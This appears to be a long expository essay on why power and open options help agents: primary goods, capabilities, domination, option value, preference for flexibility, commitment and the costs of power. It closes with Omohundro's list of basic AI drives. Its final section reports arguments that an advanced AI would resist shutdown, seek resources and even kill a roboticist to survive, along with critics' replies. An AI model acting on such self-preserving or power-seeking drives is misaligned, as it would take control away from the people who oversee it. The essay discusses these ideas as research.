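In 1973 two critics argued that Rawls's primary goods were not neutral in the way he needed. Thomas Nagel, in *Rawls on Justice*, granted that they serve individual plans of life well, but argued that they are much less useful to someone who believes a good life is possible only in a certain kind of society, such as one that works together to develop people's higher capacities and suppress the baser ones. Adina Schwartz, in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods*, gave the example of a socialist who thinks that wealth beyond a modest level is bad for the person who has it.

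Rawls's reply that people can refuse a larger share answers the case of the monk, but not that of someone who wants to live in a community where nobody is rich. Being free to turn money down doesn't help this person, because the neighbours may accept it. The harm comes from the options everyone else has. Treating such people as rare exceptions would not be enough either, because when their plans compete with individualistic ones, a society that hands out more money and more freedom to spend it helps the individualistic plans more.

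In later work, above all *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982) and *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls instead based the list of primary goods on a moral idea of citizens as free and equal people with two capacities. They can understand justice and act on it, and they can form, revise and pursue an idea of what is good in life. Primary goods are what citizens need to develop and use these capacities. He also conceded that a just society cannot be neutral in its effects, and that some ways of life will do badly in it.

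This makes the list easier to defend and much narrower, since it now describes only what citizens of a democracy need as citizens, rather than what any rational agent would want. The critics refuted the claim about every rational person. They were never really targeting the claim that money and freedom help with most of the plans people actually have, which is as plausible as it was before the exchange.

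### Equal means and unequal abilities

The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection in *Equality of What?*, a 1979 lecture. Rawls compared people by the goods they hold, and Sen thought this overlooked what the goods do for them. Suppose two people have the same income, but one uses a wheelchair in a city where the buses have steps. The wheelchair user pays for taxis that the other does not need, has less left for everything else, and may still be unable to reach much of the city. Illness, pregnancy, age and climate also affect how much a person can do with the same means.

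Sen proposed looking at capabilities, which are the things a person is actually able to do or be, such as moving about, being well fed or taking part in the life of the community. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. A capability set is therefore a set of options, and it corresponds closely to power in the sense of the range of outcomes an agent can reach. Dowding argues that capabilities are the same thing as individual power. He also thinks that once resources are measured relationally, Sen's view is closer to resource-based theories than it looks.

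Rawls answered that his index was meant for citizens whose needs fall within a normal range, and that legislators could deal with illness and accident once they knew how common these were and what treatment cost. That is a reasonable division of labour for a theory of justice, but Sen's point still applies to the claim that money is a universal means, because money is useful to nearly everyone but to very different degrees. Abilities are a better measure of a person's power than possessions, though possessions are much easier to count.

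### Living under power that nobody uses

Someone can lack options without being under anybody's power. Lukes describes a city where ordinary people can't find decent housing because of the uncoordinated decisions of renters, lenders, developers and planners, none of whom intended the result. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit considered the reverse case, in which a person has many options but only because somebody else permits it.

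In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit says that one person dominates another to the extent that the first can interfere arbitrarily in the second's choices, that is, without having to take the second's interests and opinions into account. His standard example is the slave of a kindly master. If the master never gives an unwelcome order, the slave can do as much as a free person could. The slave is still dominated, because the master could change his mind at any time and nobody could stop him.

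Pettit holds that freedom from domination is a primary good in Rawls's sense, something people have reason to want whatever else they want. A dominated person finds it hard to plan because they depend on someone else's mood. They also have to watch what the powerful want, flatter them and keep out of their way. Lukes gives the political example of writers and journalists who censor themselves under an authoritarian regime, which then doesn't need to silence them. Finally, both sides know about the inequality, which makes it hard for them to meet as equals.

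Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who understand freedom as the absence of interference, reply that their own view already explains most of this. Two tenants might each have a 2% chance of losing their home in the coming year. One has a secure lease in an old building that the city might condemn. The other has a landlord who can evict at will, and keeps the risk low by never complaining about the damp. Unlike the first tenant, the second cannot count on being able to both complain and stay. On Carter and Kramer's view, the second tenant therefore has fewer combinations of options, and domination is bad because it makes interference more likely or makes people give up other options to avoid it.

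The reply is convincing for the tenant who keeps quiet, but less so when the landlord is so good-natured that the tenant could complain every week and be just as safe. Pettit still counts this tenant as dominated. An agent that was certain of the landlord's character and cared only about which outcomes it could reach would have no reason to pay for a lease. A person might pay for one anyway, because they don't want to depend on someone else's permission. That wish is about their standing with another person, which a count of reachable outcomes leaves out.

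## Economists put a value on open options

Many people pay to keep choices open because, unlike the tenant who pays for a lease, they don't yet know what they will want or what the world will be like when they have to decide. A traveller who buys a refundable ticket is one example. In the 1960s and 1970s, economists began to work out how much this flexibility is worth.

In the usual economic account of planning, a person ranks complete plans for the future and picks the best one now. Koopmans's *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962, published 1964) proposed a more modest account, in which the person chooses a set of future possibilities today and picks one from that set later. Today's choice therefore matters both for what it brings immediately and for the options it leaves open.

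### Land that nobody can restore

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) applied this idea to the development of natural areas. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*, published the same year, studied the same kind of decision.

Suppose a dam in a valley would supply power worth 10 in each of two periods, and nobody could remove it once it was built. Without the dam, the valley would be worth 8 to visitors in the first period. In the second, it would be worth 16 if visitors keep coming or 2 if they lose interest, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The planner will know which by the start of the second period.

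A planner who replaces the uncertain figure with its average, 9, will build now, because building now gives 10 + 10 = 20, while waiting a period and then building gives 8 + 10 = 18. But this planner has ignored what they will learn. If the visitors keep coming, a planner who waited can keep the valley and get 16. If they don't, the planner can build and get 10. The average is 13, so waiting is worth 8 + 13 = 21, and the planner should wait.

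The difference between the two estimates of waiting, here 3, is what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as

E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]),

where B₀ and B₁ are the second-period benefits without and with development, and E means the average over what might happen. The first term is the average result of choosing after learning, and the second is the best average result of choosing before. The difference is never negative, because the planner is free to ignore what they learn. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk either, since the planner in the example cares only about averages. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had simply used the average and left this value out.

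Waiting is not always the cautious choice, however. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Development itself is sometimes the way to learn, as when a company has to drill to find out how much oil lies under a valley. Delay can also do permanent damage. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that both the costs of a policy and the benefits at stake may be irreversible. A government that puts off building pollution-control equipment avoids spending money it can't recover, but the pollution released in the meantime may do irreversible harm.

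The result is also less general than the dam example suggests. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the prospect of learning favours holding back from irreversible investment in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

### A factory worth building, but not yet

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to firms in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In their example, a firm can spend 1,600 to build a factory and can never recover the money. The factory makes one unit a year forever, starting immediately, with no further costs. A unit sells for 200 now. Next year the price will rise to 300 or fall to 100, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%, so receiving 1 every year, starting next year, is worth 10 today.

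The average future price is 200, so building now brings 200 at once and later sales worth 2,000. After paying for the factory, the firm gains 600 on average. This is the investment's net present value, and the usual textbook advice is to invest whenever it is positive.

If the firm waits a year, it can see the new price before it decides. At a price of 300, the factory would bring in 300 + 3,000 = 3,300, a gain of 1,700. At 100 it would bring in only 1,100, so the firm would not build. The average gain is 850, which is worth 850/1.1 = 773 today. Waiting is therefore worth 173 more than building now, and this difference is the option value.

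The 173 is the benefit of waiting minus its cost. Waiting lets the firm avoid a loss of 500 in the bad case, which is worth 227 today. The firm misses a year's sales of 200 but gains 145 by paying for the factory a year later, a net cost of 55.

If the price will instead become 220 or 180, building now is still worth 600, because the average price is the same. A firm that waits will gain 820 or 380, an average of 600, which is worth only 545 today. The firm would build at either price, so learning the price first wouldn't change its decision, and it should build now. With an average price of 200, waiting is better only if the price will move by more than about 65 in either direction.

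Irreversibility and the arrival of information matter just as much as uncertainty, as other changes to the example make clear:

| Change to the example | Value of building now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 773 |
| The price will become 220 or 180 | 600 | 545 |
| The firm can resell the factory next year for 1,600 | 827 | 773 |
| The firm must decide next year before it sees the new price | 600 | 545 |

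A long delay also reduces the option's value. If the price stays at 200 for three years before it moves, waiting for the news is worth 639, still more than building now. If it stays there for four years, waiting is worth 581, and the firm should build now. Rivals have a similar effect. The firm should wait only if the chance that somebody else takes the opportunity during the first year is below about 22%.

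Fisher proves that the firm's option value and the value of leaving the valley alone have the same mathematical form. Postponing the factory is valuable only because the firm expects to learn something while it can still act on it. He also cites Dixit and Pindyck's comparison of the firm's position to a call option on the stock market, which is a right, but not a duty, to buy a share at a fixed price.

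The factory example shows that gaining control and keeping options open, which the idea of power usually combines, can conflict. The firm would control more production if it built the factory, but it would keep more options open by holding on to its money. Whether it is better to gain power or to keep options open depends on prices, delays and rivals.

Some evidence suggests that firms behave as the theory predicts. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared the theory with Canadian copper mines' decisions to invest in capacity. The theory accounted well for both the size and timing of the investments, while the test rejected the net present value rule. But mining suits the theory unusually well, because most of the money spent on a mine is lost if it closes, and the price of copper is uncertain but easy to observe.

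### Not knowing one's own tastes

The firm always wants money and is uncertain only about the price. Koopmans was interested in people who are uncertain about their own future preferences. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, showed how this uncertainty could explain a person's choice between menus, meaning sets from which they will later pick one item.

Write A ≿ B if the person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, and A ~ B if they like both equally. Kreps assumes a finite number of items and a person who can rank all the menus consistently. He adds two conditions:

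1. If A contains everything in B, then A ≿ B. Extra items never make a menu worse.
2. If A ~ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ~ A ∪ B ∪ C for every menu C. Here A ∪ B is the menu with all the items from both. If the items in B add nothing to A, they still add nothing when A has already grown by the items in C.

Kreps proves that a ranking of menus meets both conditions exactly when there are a list of possible future tastes, s, and a utility U(x, s) for each item x under each taste, such that the person ranks menus by

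V(A) = Σₛ max U(x, s), with the maximum taken over the items x in A.

In words, the person imagines each possible taste in turn, finds the best item on the menu for it, and adds up the results.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a graduate who is unsure whether she will prefer civil engineering or teaching. Under one possible taste she would value engineering at 3 and teaching at 0, and under the other she would value engineering at 1 and teaching at 2. Adding up the value of her best available option under each taste gives 3 + 1 = 4 for engineering alone, 0 + 2 = 2 for teaching alone, and 3 + 2 = 5 for a menu with both. Jill will therefore give something up to keep teaching available, even though engineering is the better choice if she has to commit now. If she were sure of her taste, a menu would be worth only as much as its best item.

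The second condition follows from the same picture. If teaching adds nothing to a menu that includes engineering, engineering must be at least as good as teaching under every possible taste. Adding nursing to the menu doesn't change that, so teaching still adds nothing.

The theorem shows only that people choose as if they had such a list of tastes. More than one list can fit the same choices. A taste that is twice as likely but half as intense contributes the same to the sum, so we cannot use Jill's choices between menus to separate how probable she thinks a taste is from how much she would care. In 2001, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini extended the choices to menus of lotteries in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, which let them identify a single set of possible tastes, though not their probabilities.

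The first condition is also an assumption about people, and it may be false. For example, a dieter may prefer a menu without cake. The condition also depends on who will choose. Foster remarks that if a mortal enemy were going to pick from the menu, extra items could only do harm.

In Kreps's argument, Jill is unsure of her own preferences, so she has a reason of her own to keep options open. The agent facing the two doors did not, because it knew exactly which prize it wanted, and the observer was the one who didn't know. An agent with fixed goals has a reason to keep options open only if something else is uncertain. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) mentions one common case, in which the preferred item may no longer be available when the time comes to choose.

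### Counting options

Some economists wanted to measure how much freedom a set of options offers without asking what the person likes. If Jill becomes an engineer because society allows her no other job, she seems less free than if she had chosen engineering from twenty jobs, though her job is the same. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* denies that freedom of choice has value in itself, because plausible conditions on such value contradict one another. Power can still be a means to other goals, since that only requires options to be useful. But comparing amounts of power requires some measure, and counting options is the simplest.

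Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three conditions imply ranking menus by their number of options. Here A ≿ B means that menu A offers at least as much freedom as B, and A ≻ B means that it offers more.

- **No choice:** {x} ~ {y}. All menus with a single item offer the same freedom.
- **Some choice:** {x, y} ≻ {x}. Two items offer more freedom than one of them alone.
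- **Independence:** if z is in neither menu, then A ≿ B exactly when A ∪ {z} ≿ B ∪ {z}. Adding the same item to both menus, or taking it away from both, does not change their order.

The only ranking that meets all three conditions orders menus by their number of items. The no-choice condition gives {a} ~ {b}, and adding c to both gives {a, c} ~ {b, c} by independence. Swapping one item at a time shows that any two menus of the same size rank equally. A larger menu contains a part the same size as the smaller one, plus at least one extra item, so the some-choice condition, extended by independence, makes the larger menu rank higher.

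Each condition looks harmless, but together they have odd consequences. Suppose one person can travel to work only by train and another only in a blue car. Each has one option, so they have the same freedom. Now give each of them the option of a red car as well. By independence, they still have the same freedom, so a choice between a train and a red car offers no more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red one. The conditions also imply that ten cars in ten colours offer more freedom than a train and a car, though most people would say they offer less.

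Counting also ignores quality. Foster borrows Sen's example of two menus, one with a "great", a "terrific" and a "wonderful" option, the other with a "bad", an "awful" and a "dismal" one. Counting ranks them equally because each has three options. Foster traces this result to the no-choice condition. If he keeps that condition and weakens the other two until hardly anyone would reject them, the only possible rankings are counting, counting up to some maximum, and treating all menus as equal.

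Later measures were designed to take diversity into account. Pattanaik and Xu themselves, in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice* (2000), divided a menu into groups of similar items and counted the smallest number of groups needed. On this measure ten cars count as one option, and a train and a car count as two. Its drawback is that it doesn't allow for degrees of similarity. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe allowed for them in *A Theory of Diversity* (2002) by giving each feature a weight and adding up the weights of all the features found somewhere on the menu. Suppose that travelling by road and travelling by rail each have a weight of 5, and each colour of car has a weight of 0.1. One car then scores 5.1, ten cars in ten colours score 6, and an unpainted train and a red car score 10.1.

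This measure has the same form as Kreps's formula if each feature is treated as a possible taste, under which the person values only items with that feature, and the weights are treated as utilities. The similarity shows that somebody has to supply the weights. Colour gets a low weight because few people care much about the colour of the car they take to work, but a museum of car design would weight it differently. A measure of diversity therefore avoids the absurd results of counting options by bringing back information about what people might want.

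Foster shows that a little of this information helps a lot in comparing menus. He says that one menu offers at least as much effective freedom as another if its best item is at least as good under every preference the person might turn out to have. Kamala, for example, wants films with as much dancing and as little fighting as possible on some nights, and the reverse on others. A menu with the film that has the most dancing and the film that has the most fighting beats any two films in between on either kind of night. But if Kamala might have any preferences at all, one menu is sure to beat another only if it contains everything on the other menu and more, so most pairs of menus can't be ranked.

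In 1995 the economist Kenneth Arrow filled these gaps by giving each possible preference a probability and ranking menus by the average utility of their best item. Foster notes that this can amount to simply counting the items on each menu when every preference ranking is possible and equally likely. The observer in the corridor was in that position, so the value of the second door depended only on the number of prizes behind it.

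## When agents do better with fewer options or less power

Kreps's condition that extra items never make a menu worse fits most of everyday life. In *Ulysses Revisited*, the first chapter of *Ulysses Unbound*, the political theorist Jon Elster (2000) grants that most people would rather have more money than less, and a choice of jobs rather than one. But he was interested in the exceptions. Rational people sometimes throw options away, pay others to remove them, or turn down power, for several unrelated reasons.

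### A driver without a steering wheel

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each would like the other to swerve. Suppose they value the outcomes as follows, with the first driver's number given first:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| First driver goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If the other driver swerves with probability p, swerving is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p on average, and going straight is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p. The two are equal when p = 1/2. So if both drivers swerve half the time, neither can do better by changing, which game theorists call the mixed equilibrium. Each driver gets 2.5 on average, and they crash one time in four.

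Now suppose the first driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window while the second driver is watching. The second driver can get 2 by swerving or 1 by going straight, so the second driver swerves and the first gets 4.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". One of his examples is a buyer who wants a house for $16,000 but would pay up to $20,000. A seller who knows this has no reason to believe the buyer's refusal to pay more than $16,000. But the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third person, forfeiting $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, so the buyer would really refuse it, and the seller must accept $16,000 or lose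 the sale.

The bet helps the buyer only if the seller knows about it. In Chicken, if the second driver fails to notice the missing wheel and still swerves half the time, the first driver gets 4 or 1 with equal probability. That averages 2.5, the same as before, but the first driver can no longer swerve to avoid a crash. The other side may also undo a commitment. Schelling points out that the seller could find the third person and offer a small sum to cancel the bet.

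Giving up options to gain an advantage is most dangerous when both sides do it. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter, where signing an offer makes it binding. If their letters cross, each has promised to insist on a price the other has promised to refuse, and there is no sale. In Chicken, if both drivers remove their steering wheels, neither can swerve, and each gets a payoff of 1.

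Suppose both drivers decide at the same moment whether to throw the wheel away, and only then see what the other has done. Let q be the probability that the other driver throws theirs away. A driver who throws the wheel away gets 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q on average. A driver who keeps it gets 2 if the other has thrown theirs away and 2.5 if both still have theirs, which averages 2.5 − 0.5q. These are equal when q = 0.6. If nothing marks out one driver as the one who should commit, and both therefore commit with probability 0.6, each gets only 2.2 on average and they crash 40% of the time. Drivers who can't remove their wheels get 2.5 on average and crash 25% of the time. So giving both drivers the option to commit leaves both worse off.

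The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn had the same worry about states. In a passage that The New York Review of Books quoted in 1965, he warned that governments may learn "only after peace has failed" that they can't all stand firm on incompatible positions.

### Which Ulysses should the crew obey?

People also limit their own options when there is no opponent. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast and to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go.

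Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, used this passage as the epigraph to an explanation of why ordinary consumers might want to do something similar. Suppose a person gives full weight to a pleasure today, a weight of 1/2 to one tomorrow and 1/3 to one the day after. The person can spend some money on a pleasure of 5.2 today, 10 tomorrow or 16 the day after. Today, these are worth 5.2, 5 and 5.33, so the best plan is to wait two days. But tomorrow the 10 will have full weight and the 16 will count as only 8, so the person will abandon the plan and spend the money then, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

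Strotz proved that this conflict disappears only if the weight falls by the same proportion with each period of delay. If the weight halved with each day of waiting, for example, the person would compare tomorrow with the day after in the same way today as they would tomorrow.

Someone who doesn't foresee the conflict ends up with the outcome worth 5, the worst of the three as seen from today. Someone who foresees it can choose the best plan they will actually follow, which is to spend the money now and get 5.2. Or they can put the money in an account that stays locked until the day after tomorrow and get 5.33. Strotz called this last strategy precommitment.

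In the essay *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust, the one who gave the order or the one who shouts to be set free. The same question applies to Strotz's saver. The locked account is the best choice by today's weights, but tomorrow it will force the saver to accept something worth 8 when they could have had 10. Whether the lock makes the saver better off depends on which day's weights we use.

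Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, avoid this problem by assuming that the person's preferences stay the same and that temptation is a cost. Their example is someone who, in the morning, prefers a vegetarian lunch, but knows that a hamburger will be tempting by lunchtime. For each meal x, u(x) is its value to someone who has committed to it in advance, and v(x) is how tempting it is. The value of a menu A is

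U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y are both items on the menu. The person chooses the meal with the highest u + v, and the most tempting meal on the menu sets the amount to subtract.

Suppose the vegetarian meal has u = 5 and v = 1, and the hamburger has u = 2 and v = 3. A restaurant that serves only the vegetarian meal is worth 5, and one that serves only hamburgers is worth 2. If a restaurant serves both, the person orders the vegetarian meal, because 5 + 1 = 6 is more than 2 + 3 = 5. But the menu is worth 6 − 3 = 3, so adding the hamburger has made lunch worse by 2 even though the person didn't eat it. If the hamburger were more tempting, with v = 5, the person would order it and the menu would be worth 2.

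This is a direct exception to Kreps's first condition, and here the person clearly gains when the option disappears. Gul and Pesendorfer assume instead that a combination of two menus ranks no higher than the better one and no lower than the worse one. Extra items can therefore do harm, but the condition excludes Jill's reason for preferring a menu with both engineering and teaching to a menu with only one of them. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that it also rules out temptations that build up to make two menus together worse than either alone. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, also criticise the condition.

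Neither account gives an agent a reason to discard an option if its weights on future outcomes fall at a constant rate and it doesn't suffer from resisting temptation. It may still have Schelling's reason, which depends on other agents.

### Governments that tie their own hands

Governments can have a similar reason to the consumer's for binding themselves, but theirs works through other people's expectations. As Fischer (1988) explains, economists who wanted fixed rules for monetary policy long faced the obvious objection that a policymaker who is free to choose can always adopt the policy a rule would require, so freedom seemed at least as good.

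*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can do better with fewer options, because people predict what it will do and act on that in advance. Suppose a government would like nobody to build on a flood plain, but would build dams if there were houses there. If people know this, they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. If the government could not build dams, people would not build the houses, which is the outcome it wanted. Similarly, once an invention exists, it is best for everyone to be free to copy it, but inventors who expect the government to allow copying have little reason to invent.

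Their main example is inflation. Suppose the unemployment rate, in percent, is 5 plus the inflation people expect minus actual inflation. The government wants to minimize the sum of unemployment and a quarter of the square of inflation. Whatever inflation people expect, each extra point of actual inflation reduces unemployment by one point, and this lowers the sum until inflation reaches 2%. The government therefore chooses 2%, but people know this and expect 2%, so unemployment stays at 5% and the sum is 5 + 1 = 6.

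If a law prevents the government from creating any inflation, people expect none, unemployment is still 5%, and the total cost is 5. The government would like people to expect no inflation and then surprise them with 2%, which would cut unemployment to 3% and the total cost to 4. But because it can do this, people won't expect zero. Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymaker in such cases isn't short-sighted and may understand the economy perfectly well. The committee that awarded them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics said the problem affects many policy decisions.

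A planner deciding about a dam in an empty valley is never worse off for keeping an option open, because the river doesn't react to what the planner might do. But when others can foresee an agent's choices, having an option it would be tempted to use can leave the agent worse off, even if it never uses that option.

### Is binding oneself a use of power?

If power is the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, then the ability to commit is a kind of power. In a game of chicken, a driver who can remove the steering wheel can win for certain if the other driver can't do the same, while a driver who can't remove it can't be sure of winning. Throwing the wheel away uses up this power, just as buying a house uses up money. The government that passes a law against inflation likewise gets 5% unemployment with no inflation, which it could not have reached while it was free to inflate. Ulysses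 can tie himself up only because he has a crew who will carry out his orders. Schelling notes that some agents have more of this ability than others, since a democratic government may be able to tie itself to public opinion in a way that a totalitarian one cannot.

This defence preserves the claim that power is useful but weakens its predictions. The driver, the government and the subjects in Hobbes who hand their power to a sovereign all value the ability to bring about outcomes, including the ability to commit, even though they don't keep as many options open as possible. But an observer who knows only that agents value this ability often can't predict whether an agent will keep an option or destroy it.

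The defence also becomes empty if we describe every surrender of power as a clever use of it, because then no behaviour could count against the claim. To avoid this, we have to say which outcomes the agent could reach before it acted, and check that the surrender led to a better one than it could have reached otherwise.

Some cases fail that check. Suppose the first driver's steering simply breaks, and the second driver sees it happen. The first driver still gets 4, without choosing anything or using any ability. Schelling mentions governments that receive foreign help only because they are too weak to collect taxes. These agents do better because they have less power, so power is not always an advantage.

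It is less clear that such cases count against the claim that power helps with most goals, because weakness helps when a particular opponent responds to it in a way that suits a particular goal. If a driver in a game of chicken has broken steering, either the other driver gives way or both crash. That suits a driver who wants to win, but not one who wants to be polite or to stop and talk to the other driver. A working steering wheel would be useful for all three goals.

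### The effort of choosing

Comparing options also takes time and attention. If examining each prize behind the door lowered the agent's payoff by 0.01, and it had to decide in advance how many to examine, it would choose nine, the same number as when each prize had a price.

Some psychologists go further and say that having many options can make people less willing to choose at all, or less satisfied with what they choose, an effect they call choice overload. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of virtually zero. In a later analysis of only the studies in which people had no earlier preferences or expertise and were under no time pressure, the average was 0.04 standard deviations, still close to zero.

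Although the average effect was zero, some studies found strong overload and others found more satisfaction from larger choices. *Choice overload*, a later meta-analysis of 99 observations covering 7,202 people, identifies four things that influence the effect: how complex the set of options is, how difficult the decision is, how unsure people are of their preferences, and what they are trying to achieve by choosing. In earlier experiments, Scheibehenne and his co-authors had tested a list of possible causes, including the perceived variety of the options and differences between German and American students. The Psychologist reports that only having to justify one's choice increased overload.

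The evidence is therefore against a general rule that more options make people worse off, but it supports the claim that they sometimes do. Uncertain preferences complicate the economic account of flexibility. Jill gains from a longer menu because she doesn't know whether she will prefer engineering or teaching, but the same uncertainty may make a long menu harder for her to use.

Extra options don't cause these problems if an agent can easily ignore them. A shopper can often do so by buying the usual brand. Ignoring the other brands is harder when someone will ask why the shopper didn't choose one of them, which may be why having to justify a choice makes a difference.

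### The price of more power

An agent that wants more power usually has to give something up to try for it, and it may fail. Suppose an agent values its present position at 0.6. It can keep that position or try to take control of something that would raise the value to 0.9, but failure would leave it with 0.1. The attempt is worthwhile only if 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) is more than 0.6, which means that the probability of success, p, must be above 62.5%. If trying also lowers the value of either outcome by 0.05, the threshold rises to about 69%. If the agent already values its position at 0.85, it should try only if its chance of success is above about 94%, even without that extra loss. So an agent that is already doing well has much less reason to take risks for power, although it would still find more power useful.

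Some positions of power are also a burden. In industries with few sellers, one firm often sets the price and the others follow. Schelling says that small firms may avoid this role because it is unprofitable, and leave it to the largest firm, which has no choice.

Other agents may also react to an agent's growing power. Suppose three countries each have an army of 4. If one attacks another, the third can help the victim, so the attacker faces 8 with 4. One country now builds its army up to 5. It could defeat either of the others alone, so they form an alliance against it. It has gained 1 in strength but lost a possible ally worth 4, and it now faces 8 with 5. Further growth helps it only if it can get beyond 8, or hide its growth, before the others respond. The threat of an alliance therefore discourages slow, visible growth much more than fast or secret growth.

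An advantage in resources can be worth less than it seems, even against a single weaker opponent. Hirshleifer (1991, *The Paradox of Power*) observes that poorer or smaller contestants often improve their position relative to richer ones, because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. Suppose two neighbours have resources of 70 and 30, and each divides them between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, which they split in proportion to what each spent on fighting. Each does best to spend 25 on fighting if the other does the same. If the richer one spent 26, its share would rise to 26/51, but the pool would fall from 50 to 49, and it would get slightly less than 25. The richer neighbour therefore spends just over a third of its resources on fighting, and the poorer one five sixths. They produce 45 and 5, and each ends up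 with 25.

The poorer neighbour started with 30% of the resources and ended with half of the income. Both are worse off in absolute terms, because they spent half of their combined resources on fighting. Hirshleifer thinks the same mechanism helps explain why political struggles often redistribute income from rich to poor.

The result depends on how decisive the conflict is, meaning how much extra spending improves a side's chance of winning or its share of the prize. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith conclude in a later chapter, also titled *The Paradox of Power*, that the richer side increases its share only when conflict is decisive enough. In the example, a side that spends twice as much as its rival gets twice the rival's share, so a side with 80 against 20 would end up with about 55% of the pool. If spending twice as much brought sixteen times the rival's share, the richer side would end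 up with about 85%, more than it started with. The conclusion also changes if winning once makes it easier to win again, as it does for a government that gains control of the army and the police. Both sides then have more to fight for, and fights between unequal sides can become long and severe.

These drawbacks limit how far an agent will pursue power, but they don't make power less useful. They depend on the agent's rivals and current position, which its goals don't determine.

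### Options that stay open for ever

An agent that stays in the corridor can still reach the violin, the bicycle or the telescope, but it doesn't have any of them yet. Its options are valuable only because it will eventually use one, which means giving up the others. A chess player who sacrifices a queen to force checkmate similarly gives up possible moves to win the game.

An agent may do best by accumulating resources first and giving them up later. Suppose an agent starts with 1 unit of money, which doubles every day if left unspent, and wants to spend as much as possible within ten days. It should save for nine days and spend all 512 units on the tenth. An observer would see the agent only accumulate money for nine days, then give it all up on the last.

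Without the deadline, waiting one more day is always better than spending today, but an agent that always waits never spends anything. It has to pick a day to stop waiting, even though one more day would have been better. If it is impatient enough to value money spent tomorrow less than half as much as money spent today, it should spend the money at once.

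## Lists of drives for AI, and an early single measure

The agent whose money doubles every day should save for nine days, no matter what it plans to buy on the tenth. Between 2005 and 2014, two groups of researchers looked for other things that would help an agent whatever its goals. Those worried about advanced AI listed things such as survival and resources. Those in artificial life, which studies living things by simulating simple versions of them, proposed a single numerical measure.

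### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote the best-known early list. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in a conference volume in 2008, argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. By "drives" Omohundro means tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he illustrated them with a robot that only wants to play chess. The paper argues that a sufficiently advanced system will try to:

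1. improve itself, because a better algorithm or a faster way of learning will help it for the rest of its existence;
2. be rational, which means expressing its goals as a utility function and maximising expected utility, because others can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences;
3. preserve its utility function, because a future version with different goals would stop serving the present ones;
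4. keep its measure of success accurate, because adding to a counter of games won doesn't win any games;
5. protect itself, because a robot that someone has switched off plays no chess;
6. acquire resources and use them efficiently, because space, time, matter and energy help with almost every goal.

The argument for the second drive is the least obvious. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will keep paying to travel in a circle and never be better off by its own standards. Omohundro thinks competitors push people and animals towards consistency by exploiting such mistakes, but that this corrects only the mistakes competitors have found, while a machine that can inspect its own design would look for all of them. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet a cunning bookmaker, loses little by having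 some inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them.

Omohundro allows exceptions to the third drive. In one, suggested by the researcher Carl Shulman, an agent might add a taste for revenge to its utility function and let others see it, to deter attacks. This is a commitment like the house buyer's bet in Schelling.

The harmful behaviour follows from the fifth and sixth drives. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the robot expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, and nothing in its goal counts against murder, so it kills the roboticist. This example assumes that killing is the robot's best way to survive, as well as that survival is useful. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, replies that a sufficiently intelligent agent would foresee "the villagers" coming with pitchforks and torches, and would see that ignoring others works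 only briefly. He also reports Fox and Shulman's answer that the AI may be too powerful for humans to threaten. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how powerful the AI is compared with everyone else, which the list of drives does not specify.

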